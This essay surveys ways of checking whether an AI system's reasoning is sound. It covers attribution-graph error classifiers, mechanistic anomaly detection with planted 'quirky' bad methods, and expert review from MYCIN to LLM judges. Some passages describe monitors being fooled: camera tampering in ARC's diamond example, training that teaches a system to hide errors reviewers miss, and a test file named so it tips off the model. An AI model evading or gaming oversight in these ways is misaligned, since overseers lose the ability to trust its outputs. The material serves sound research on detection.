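Reading attribution graphs by hand takes an expert an hour or two per prompt, so automating the judgement would help. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones by the structure of their graphs.

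The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step. They kept the parts of each graph that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarised what remained as a list of numbers. Some numbers describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features are active and how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is. Others describe how active and influential the individual features are, and in which layers they lie. A third group describes how the graph is connected, such as how dense it is and whether a few nodes act as hubs. They trained the classifier on these numbers and on labels marking each step as correct or incorrect.

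The problems came from three sets: arithmetic expressions, GSM8K school maths problems, and logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect steps. The second column gives the best result from ten simpler methods, and the remaining columns give the graph classifier's results by the problems it was trained on.

| Tested on | Best simpler method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
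|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The graph classifier beat all ten alternatives when it was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Two ordinary probes, which use the average activation over a step, scored only 0.53 to 0.56. The graphs therefore contain information about errors that simple probes of the same model miss.

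The scores are less impressive when the classifier is used as a practical check, because errors are rare. In the arithmetic set, 1.2% of steps are incorrect. To catch 95% of these errors, the classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right. The method also needs too much computing power for routine use, so Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument.

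The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on logic did worse than chance on GSM8K, and vice versa. If unsound reasoning left one recognisable mark on a model's computation, training on one task should have helped on another. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, but this requires labelled errors from every kind of task, and the coherence methods were meant to avoid the need for such labels.

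It is also unclear how much the classifier depends on the route itself. On arithmetic, removing the numbers that describe the shape of the graph lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, and removing either of the other groups lowered it more. The classifier seems to rely more on the activity of particular features and the model's uncertainty than on the pattern of connections.

Zhao and colleagues used two interventions to check that the classifier's signals were related to the errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers traced the warning to a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They set the feature to zero and let the model continue. It added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7, and reached the correct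 answer, 147. In the other, they corrected an error by boosting a feature that was not active enough.

The first intervention shows convincingly that this one feature drove the early multiplication. But when addition is the only sensible alternative, blocking multiplication makes a correct next step quite likely. Two repaired errors are also too few to establish how often the classifier's warnings identify a cause.

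A more basic problem is that the labelling procedure tends to remove steps that are right for the wrong reasons. For the logic and arithmetic sets, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if two checks agreed about it. A larger language model judged whether the step was valid, and a program tested whether the simplified expression still had the same value as the original. If an invalid step happens to preserve the value, the program accepts it but a competent model rejects it, so the step is dropped. This makes the labels cleaner, but it limits what the results can show. The high score on arithmetic is evidence that graphs help to find wrong steps, but it leaves open whether they would detect an invalid step that happens to give the right value.

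### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An examiner who already trusts some of a model's outputs may not need an account of good reasoning. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in ARC's 2022 plan, tests whether the model produced a new output in the same way as the trusted ones.

The leading example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and in the trusted examples they show the diamond because it is there. Someone then proposes a plan for guarding the vault, and the system predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera. That could be because the diamond will be safe, or because a thief will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted images are the same either way. ARC proposes finding the explanation for the system's predictions on the trusted examples and testing whether it also explains the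 new prediction.

Real models may have many ways of reaching the same prediction, so the proposal includes a rule for choosing which to trust. Suppose that on the trusted examples the diamond appears on camera for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of the time), a guard stops the thief (9.5%), or someone has tampered with the cameras (0.5%). The examiner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases is therefore a possible list of the good ones. Every such list includes "nobody tries" and "a guard stops the thief", but one leaves out tampering. If the prediction for a new plan depends on tampering, that list doesn't explain it, and the examiner rejects the plan.

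The rule depends on rarity, so it can also reject good solutions. If the trusted examples included no attempted thefts, a new defence would look as suspicious as tampering. ARC acknowledges this and suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody comes, or when a defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with both, the readings agree only because the thief made them agree. On this proposal, the value of agreement as evidence depends on its source, so the examiner should trace the two readings back to where their causes first meet.

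The plan had a large gap because ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of what an explanation of a model's behaviour is. It also tests whether an answer was produced for the usual reason, which may not be the right one. For example, Bang and colleagues trained a network on digits with matching colours. That network would use the colour on every trusted image, so a detector would treat colour as normal. The method can catch an unsound route only if the trusted outputs came from sound routes.

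### Tests on models with a planted bad method

To test such detectors, researchers at EleutherAI in 2023 trained language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". The unreliable rule can still give correct answers. For example, an invented rule that checked only the last digit of a sum would correctly accept 36 + 59 = 95 and wrongly accept 36 + 59 = 85. When the Alice and Bob prompts lead to the same correct answer, a detector has to tell whether a good or a bad method produced it.

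Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a harder version of this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other topics. In the original design, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name, so the researchers used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with names absent from the detectors' training data.

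Most detectors measured how unusual a model's activations were compared with those on trusted questions. For example, if a number in the activation averages 5 on trusted questions and typically varies by 2, a value of 11 is three typical deviations away and counts as suspicious. Other detectors used estimated effects, meaning how much the balance between "Yes" and "No" would change if the researchers replaced the output of one part of the model with its average. These come closer to tracing a causal route. The table gives the average AUROC for telling Bob's questions from Alice's.

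| Model | Detector | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activations, with unlabelled test data | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | Activations only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | Estimated effects | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, with unlabelled test data | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
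| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated effects | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The "same answer" column is some of the most direct evidence available on whether internal states can separate good methods from bad ones when the answer is correct. The detectors did about as well there as elsewhere. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector based on agreement, which rephrased each question and measured how far the model's answer shifted. It scored 0.48 on the same-answer questions, no better than guessing. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.63. In this experiment, neither stable answers nor a general signal of truth helped much to detect the bad method.

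The averages hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task was almost perfect with both models. On population and sentiment questions, the average detector for Llama scored 0.49 and 0.53, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob. The population questions may have been unfair, since all the correct trusted answers were "true" and all of Alice's answers in the test were "false", but this does not explain the sentiment score.

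A more serious doubt is that the successful detectors may have found the cue for the bad method rather than the method itself. Spreading each character over 16 names made detection harder on most tasks, often much harder, so some of the earlier success came from recognising names. The new names were unfamiliar to the detector but not to the model, which had trained on all of them and may have formed an internal state representing "a Bob-type person". A detector that found this state would do equally well whether or not the answers differed, as the successful detectors did. Outside such an experiment, a shortcut may come with no cue to detect.

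Tracing causal effects also had no clear advantage over looking for unusual activations. In the table, the two methods perform about equally on Mistral, and tracing effects does slightly worse on Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The causal view might still be correct about what a check of reasons has to establish, but these estimates of causal effects were not yet good enough to clearly improve detection.

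### Can several explanations fit one network?

Tracing the causal route to an answer assumes that there is one to find. Critics object that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If so, an examiner who finds an explanation in which the reasoning is sound may have missed others in which it is not.

Méloux and colleagues made this case in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. More than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour, one part could have more than one interpretation, and more than one algorithm could match the same internal states. The result assumes that explanations are judged by the usual standards, which are how well they reproduce the network's behaviour and its response to interventions. Each network also had only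 a single task, and fewer explanations may fit a large model that has to handle many tasks with the same parts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) contains a more general result. To claim that a network follows an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "the state is Texas". Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the mapping's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions that include each layer keeping different inputs distinct. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models could not perform.

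Suppose the pupil's scratch paper says only "16/64". A reader who is good at arithmetic can work out that the common factor is 16 and may then report that the paper represents it, even though the reader, not the pupil, did the calculation. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful mapping can calculate the common factor from any activation that identifies the input, even if the model did not.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can pick out information already laid out plainly, but it can't do much calculation of its own. The features in an attribution graph roughly meet this standard, since each is a weighted sum with a threshold. The proof does not apply to mappings restricted in this way. But the restriction assumes that networks store information plainly, so the examiner will miss any state that the network uses in a more tangled form.

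The other reply is to choose interventions for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Suppose a pupil is simplifying 16/64, and we replace everything in the pupil's mind about the problem with what would be there for 19/95. The answer should change from 1/4 to 1/5 whether the pupil divides by the common factor or strikes out the shared digit, so the experiment cannot tell the two methods apart. Replacing it with 12/24 is much better, because dividing gives 1/2 and striking out gives 1/4. Swapping Texas for California was informative for the same reason, since the memorised link and the two-step route predicted different answers.

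Interventions help only if the researcher settles the explanation first, because passing a set of interventions is not evidence for a mapping that was adjusted until it passed them. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by naming and grouping their features before measuring the effect of changing them. Ameisen and colleagues were less strict, and report that they typically tried their interventions at a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

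Their own checks suggest that the graphs are accurate over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they changed an activation in both the replacement model and the original, the results matched reasonably well one layer later but diverged over the following layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph deserves less confidence than any single step.

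They also report that two graphs of the same model differed for one prompt, the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" With one type of replacement model, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With another type, all seven collapsed into features in the first layer. The first graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the second did not.

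For a check of reasons, such a difference may not matter. An examiner wants to know whether the model moved from the city to its country, and both graphs contain that step. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, or only good enough for prediction and control. The examiner can accept several surviving explanations if they all describe sound reasoning, as two valid ways of adding 36 and 59 would. The objection is serious when one surviving explanation is a valid method, another is a shortcut, and the examiner has no input or intervention for which they would give different results.

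## The view that experts should judge the reasoning against several criteria

If two explanations fit the same network, one describing a valid method and the other a shortcut, somebody still has to know which method is valid. For 16/64, the rules of arithmetic show this. Much of the work people want from AI systems has no such rules. A doctor choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection weighs the patient's age, allergies, symptoms and test results, and two good doctors may weigh them differently. Nobody has a formula that separates good reasoning from bad in such a case, but other doctors can often tell the difference.

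Appeal judges and journal referees already assess human reasoning this way. They consider whether the evidence is relevant, whether the author overlooked an obvious alternative, and how far the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Each answer is a matter of degree. Using a single score would mean fixing in advance how much strength on one point makes up for weakness on another, but the right trade-off varies from case to case. Supporters of expert review can add that the other checks depend on judgement too. Somebody chooses which statements a coherence check compares, and Lindsey and colleagues decided what their features represented by looking at them. On this view, it is better for qualified people to make such judgements openly.

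*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons, but may actually have relied on race or gender. Suppose an examiner traces how the model reached a recommendation and finds that a gap in a candidate's employment counted heavily. Someone must then decide whether the gap was a fair reason or a stand-in for the candidate being a mother.

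### Four standards for a belief-like state

Before judging whether a system's beliefs support its answer, an examiner has to know what the system believes. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief. They wrote for researchers who build probes, and they do not call for panels of experts. But their list suits the expert view, because a state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree and they offer no formula for combining the results.

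*Accuracy* requires that what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is in France, but not whether humans have free will. If the state expresses a degree of confidence, a researcher can grade it with a rule such as the Brier score. In one version, a probability of *x* scores 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false, so a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 for a truth and 0.19 for a falsehood. Accuracy isn't enough because the test questions must have settled answers, and on such questions many other properties coincide with truth. A probe may be detecting "true and easy to verify online" instead, and some accurate probes have failed when researchers added negated sentences.

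*Coherence* requires that the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and that they stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. A method that works for two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Coherence alone is also not enough, because properties such as "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy it too.

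*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way for every subject. Models could range from using a single direction in their activations to represent truth in every sentence to using directions that change unpredictably even within a narrow topic. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between these extremes, and report some weak evidence against strong uniformity. The criterion is partly practical, because an examiner who has tested a probe on the locations of cities can trust it on an unfamiliar subject only if the model represents truth the same way there. Uniformity alone would prove little, though, since a signal for whether a text ends in "Yes" could also be the same for every subject.

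*Use* requires the model to rely on the state to work out what to write, as a thinker relies on a belief. Suppose a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and a researcher shifts its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state. The evidence is stronger the more systematically such changes make the answers worse. But a model can use a state that isn't a belief about the question, as the image classifier used the source tag on the horse pictures. The effect of a true belief is also hard to predict without knowing what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

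Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate. Developers control what a model reads, so they could give it false evidence, and a model that drew sensible conclusions from that evidence would be reasonable but wrong. The two philosophers grant that the idea is appealing in theory, but they prefer accuracy, mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test. Nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. True beliefs also explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models trained on specially selected or artificial text might be an exception.

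This is a sensible choice for someone looking for beliefs, but a check of reasons also has to establish whether the system's other beliefs made it reasonable to give the correct answer. The pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes really does believe that the two are equal, and a state encoding that belief could do well on all four standards. So the standards can help an examiner establish what a system believes, but a judge still has to decide whether those beliefs made its answer reasonable.

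### What specialists made of MYCIN

In the 1970s, specialists tested whether the advice given by MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, was reasonable. The program asked about the patient, decided whether treatment was necessary, identified the likely organisms and chose drugs to cover them. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, compares the three studies in which outside doctors reviewed its work.

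MYCIN's developers counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if the program and the experts were both wrong. They could not judge it by whether patients got better, because a patient may die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong drug. They also could not rely on which organism the laboratory eventually found, because advice that missed a rare organism no expert would have expected might still have been good.

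| Study | Evaluators | Cases | Did they know they were judging a program? | Cases in which most approved of MYCIN's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, all from Stanford | 15 blood infections | Yes | Just under 75% |
| Second | 10, half from Stanford | 15 blood infections | Yes | About 75% |
| Third | 8, none from Stanford | 10 cases of meningitis | No | 70% |

The first study came closest to a review of MYCIN's reasoning. Each evaluator ran one case on the program and then read printouts of the others, with questions inserted at several points. The questions covered MYCIN's advice and its intermediate conclusions about whether the patient needed treatment, whether an organism found in a sample mattered, and what the organism was, so an evaluator could accept the recommended drugs but reject the diagnosis behind them.

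The developers had hoped for approval in at least 90% of cases and were disappointed to get 75%. But they did not know how a human specialist would have scored. They also saw signs that the evaluators held a computer to a stricter standard. One evaluator objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

The third study dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, put all ten prescriptions for a case into the same format, and shuffled them. The evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

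The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. A majority of evaluators approved of MYCIN's advice in 70% of cases, and of the average specialist's in 44%. The 90% target was unrealistic for anyone. Ratings rose with training, from student to resident to specialist, which suggests that the evaluators were responding to the quality of the advice.

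However, the fairer design did not test the reasoning. To hide which prescriptions came from the program, the researchers showed the evaluators only the prescriptions. A prescriber who picked the right drug after suspecting the wrong organism would have received full marks. A blind review of reasoning would have required the doctors to write down the same kinds of intermediate conclusions as the program, in the same format.

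### Making a network's internals visible to experts

A doctor could read MYCIN's conclusions because people had written its rules. A neural network has no such rules, so researchers first have to turn its behaviour or internals into something a specialist can assess.

In *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers built to distinguish melanomas from harmless marks that resemble them. A generative model produced altered versions of a photograph that looked realistic but changed the classifier's prediction. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the medically meaningful differences between them. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also on features the researchers considered undesirable, including the texture of the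 surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

In the audit, the altered images provide evidence of what changes the classifier's output, and doctors judge whether it is a good reason. Their judgement is hard to replace with a rule. Colour balance is clearly a bad reason, because it depends on the camera and the lighting. Skin texture is less clear, because sun damage can change it and also raises the risk of melanoma. The method can miss differences that doctors don't notice or can't put into words.

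Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produced the same output but had different internals. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly, by computing the colour of each point from its position. The researchers could therefore also show each neuron as a picture, by plotting its activity at every point. One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from them. The researchers trained the other set to draw the same pictures in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

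The pictures inside the bred networks looked orderly. In the one that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, while in the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, in which the network computes one thing in several disconnected pieces and mixes things that should be separate.

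A person quickly sees this difference, though no examination of the finished pictures could reveal it. This supports the expert view in that respect, but the evidence comes from tiny networks chosen because their neurons are easy to draw, and a language model's neurons do not form pictures of a skull. Expectations can also sway a reader who knows which network is which, as they seem to have swayed MYCIN's early evaluators, so such a comparison is more convincing when the reader doesn't know.

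### How far experts agree, and with whom

A panel's verdict is weak evidence if another panel would have reached a different one. The developers of MYCIN used the 800 ratings from the meningitis study to measure how often the experts agreed. Two experts chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. The experts accepted about 53.5% of all prescriptions, so two people accepting that share at random would already agree about half the time.

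In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had prescribed the same. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the organism had been identified, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators agreed on whether the prescription was acceptable.

The developers looked for an explanation that would let them correct for the disagreement, but strict or lenient evaluators, rival schools of thought, and a few unusual cases did not account for it. Yu and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases and expected more agreement on routine ones. The study still found statistically significant differences between the prescribers, because each received 80 ratings and much of the disagreement averaged out. A panel can therefore rank systems fairly well, but two experts' opinions on a single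 answer are weak evidence about it, and checking whether a particular answer rests on good reasons depends on such opinions.

The experts were more consistent with themselves than with each other. An evaluator sometimes rejected a treatment identical to the one he had recommended, or rated identical treatments differently. The developers found only 37 such inconsistencies in the 800 ratings, and some probably came from evaluators who considered the dose despite being told to ignore it.

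Psychologists have tried to use this kind of self-consistency to measure expertise when nobody knows the right answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, describe an index that Weiss and Shanteau had proposed earlier:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's responses differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again. Both are variances of the kind used in standard statistical tests. Suppose a judge marks three pieces of reasoning out of ten, twice each, and gives 9 and 8 to the first, 5 and 5 to the second, and 2 and 1 to the third. Discrimination is 24.5 and inconsistency is 0.33, and dividing the first by the second gives an index of about 74. A judge who gives 6 and 4, then 5 and 7, then 4 and 4 has an index of 1.5. A judge cannot get a high index by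 giving everything the same mark, because discrimination would then be zero.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks where they could also measure accuracy. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. The rank correlation between people's index scores and the average size of their errors was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, so the index captures some skill without using the right answers. A measure of how close each person came to the group's average response did better, at 0.70 and 0.89. Consensus works well when most people are reasonably good at the task, but a group can agree on a poor answer.

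The index checks the judge's internal consistency. Good judges should score well on it, but a high score does not show that a judge is good. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also get a high score. For example, someone who marked reasoning by its length would give the long piece a high mark both times and the short piece a low mark both times.

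### Plausible explanations can mislead a judge

Experts cannot see a system's reasoning, so they often assess an explanation of it instead. They may then approve an explanation that fits what they know about the subject but not what the system did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's textbook account of how it added 36 and 59 would have passed such a review, although the model did not add them that way.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, separate the two questions in *Evaluating Explainability*. They propose grading an explanation on four criteria. Consistency is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches one a human expert would give. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness, and usefulness is whether the explanation helps people do their task.

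The researchers illustrate the criteria with a network trained to find lesions in breast X-rays. They used 150 artificial images, half of them with a lesion, so that they knew exactly where each lesion was. Two standard methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, produced heatmaps of the areas that mattered to the network. To measure plausibility, the researchers compared the hottest area with the lesion's position. Ablation CAM scored much higher than Eigen CAM. Both were explaining the same network, so the difference came from the methods and not from how the network reasoned. The heatmaps also changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy remained stable.

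Choosing the more plausible explanation can hide a fault. For the classifier that recognised horses by the source tag, a faithful heatmap highlights the tag, which looks wrong because the tag is not part of the horse. A less faithful heatmap that highlighted the horse would look better. Experts who had both and kept the plausible one would discard the evidence of the fault. Expertise also does not fully protect against bad explanations. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people reading medical images performed worse when a computer deliberately marked the wrong places.

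An expert review therefore needs some assurance beforehand that the explanation is faithful, which the causal methods can help provide. The skin-image audit partly met this need because it began with changes that altered the classifiers' predictions.

### Language models as judges

Specialists are slow and expensive. Some of MYCIN's evaluators took more than a year to return their forms for 15 cases. Researchers who want to assess thousands of solutions usually write a rubric and have language models apply it.

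Advani obtained the figure of 50–69% for correct answers with flawed reasoning this way. The solutions came from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, working on school maths, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. According to the main text, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A solution passed if its steps averaged at least 0.8.

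Oddly, with a cut-off of 0.8, one completely wrong step is enough to fail a solution of four steps but not one of five. With a cut-off of 0.7, one wrong step would fail only solutions of up to three steps, and with 0.9, solutions of up to nine. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and raising false alarms, but gives the share of flawed solutions only for 0.8. Measuring that balance also requires knowing which solutions were really flawed, and the paper doesn't explain how this was established.

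An average is a questionable measure of reasoning because one false step can invalidate a proof, however many true steps surround it, while an error in a remark the solution never uses does no harm. Advani acknowledges that the score can miss failures of the solution as a whole.

Judges' mistakes can also inflate the number of solutions reported as flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly fails one sound step in ten and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that the judge passes all four steps of a sound solution is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the judge would report about a third of sound four-step solutions as flawed.

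The three judges agreed fairly well on a sample of 500 steps, with a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rough calculation of the same kind for MYCIN's evaluators gives about 0.18. But a line of school arithmetic is much easier to assess than a treatment for meningitis, and the models may agree because they were trained on similar text, so the higher figure doesn't show that language models are better judges than specialists.

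The scoring method is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix names different judges, from DeepSeek and Google, and gives them the yes-or-no question of whether the supplied context fully and correctly supports the step. A true step that draws on the model's general knowledge could fail under that wording. The share of flawed solutions was highest on questions that combine several facts, averaging 67.9% compared with 55.4% for maths. If these instructions were used for the published figures, their wording could explain part of that gap.

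The range of 50–69% shows how much three models differed under one rubric and one cut-off. It does not measure uncertainty about the rubric itself, which could be larger. Quoting it as the rate at which AI systems are right for the wrong reasons would be misleading, especially now that far more capable models are in use.

### Tasks on which human judgement goes wrong

Unlike disagreement among experts, an error that they all share is not visible. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, raise this concern in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The paper is about a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on keeping later AI systems safe. People would review the research and decide whether it shows that the next system is safe to deploy.

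They distinguish tasks by how easily people can check the results. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. The troublesome tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. As an example, they cite the nineteenth-century physicists who widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

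Physics recovered from the mistake because experiments eventually exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get that chance, because a dangerous system could do damage once deployed, before anyone discovers the error. A reviewer of an AI system's reasons faces a similar problem when the answer is correct, because nothing in the result reveals the error or prompts the reviewer to think again.

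Adding reviewers does not solve the problem. Suppose each of five experts is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes because they trained in the same tradition, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, and the experts agree every time.

Training can make this worse. If developers reward a system for work that reviewers approve of, it learns to avoid the errors they notice. Say a system starts with 90 errors that reviewers would notice and 10 that they would miss, and training removes 85 of the first group and none of the second. The system now makes 15 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would miss two-thirds of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a person would make. Their example is a system that builds a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its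 own aims, then gives the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check the name.

These arguments are strongest where reviewers face conclusions that nobody can check, and weaker where a dermatologist assesses a mole that a laboratory can later examine. They also give no reason to prefer a formula to an expert, because a coherence rule or a cut-off of 0.8 is a human judgement too. That judgement is made once and applied to every case, so any error in it is systematic.

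The best reply is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, a remedy that Bowkis and colleagues themselves discuss. This can help even fallible experts, as long as they judge the parts more reliably than the whole. MYCIN's first evaluators did roughly this when they judged the significance and identity of an organism separately from the choice of drugs. Someone then has to combine the judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods do this badly when the parts share a source of error. If four conclusions all depend on one misread laboratory result, approving all four provides little more evidence than approving one.

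Researchers can also measure how often reviewers go wrong by giving them work with known faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with the help of AI. The same exercise would test judges of reasoning directly if the first team hid faults in the reasoning and left every final answer correct. The share of faults the judges found would be an upper limit on how much to trust them, because the first team can only hide the kinds of fault that people have thought of.

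## The view that results and behaviour are enough

If reviewers can miss faults in the reasoning behind a correct answer, an examiner may do better to check more answers instead. On this view, a fault in reasoning matters only if it sometimes leads to a wrong answer, and people can find wrong answers without looking inside the system. The pupil who strikes out digits gets the four lucky fractions right, but a teacher who adds any fifth fraction of the same form will see a mistake without asking for the working.

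Supporters of this view can accept that reasons matter. They can say that good reasoning is valuable because it gives true answers in many situations, and that a system should be tested for that ability by trying it in many situations.

### Reliabilism

The philosophical version of this idea is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who denied that Lehrer's lawyer had knowledge, set it out in 1979. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). The believer need not be able to tell that the process is reliable. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) points out that reliability usually depends on what the world is like, so nobody can establish it by reflection alone. Vision, for example,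 would be unreliable in a world full of mirages.

Reliabilism takes into account how a belief was formed. Goldman imagines Arthur, who has good grounds for two beliefs that together imply a third. Arthur comes to hold the third through wishful thinking, or through a muddled inference that happens to reach the right conclusion. Goldman concludes that the third belief is unjustified, because both methods usually lead to false beliefs. A reliabilist can therefore agree with the causal view that the pupil's answer rests on a bad method, but considers the method bad because of its low success rate, which an examiner can measure from outside.

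It is hard to decide which success rate counts, because the rate depends on how the method is described. The pupil's method works about 1% of the time if it is "strike out the shared digit", but always works if it is "strike out the shared digit in one of the four lucky fractions". Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. An AI developer faces it whenever a model's good average on medical questions might hide a poor record on questions about children. Reliability can also change over time, as it has for weather forecasts, so a model's record may no longer apply after an update.

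Another objection comes from Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most people think he has no right to believe this, although simple reliabilism implies that he does. Users of an AI system avoid Norman's position if they have seen its record, but somebody must have checked that record independently. In another example, Roxanne "confirms" that her fuel gauge is accurate by comparing its readings with her beliefs about the tank, all of which come from the gauge. A developer who uses a model to grade its own answers risks the same mistake.

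*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies the theory to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the view that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task.

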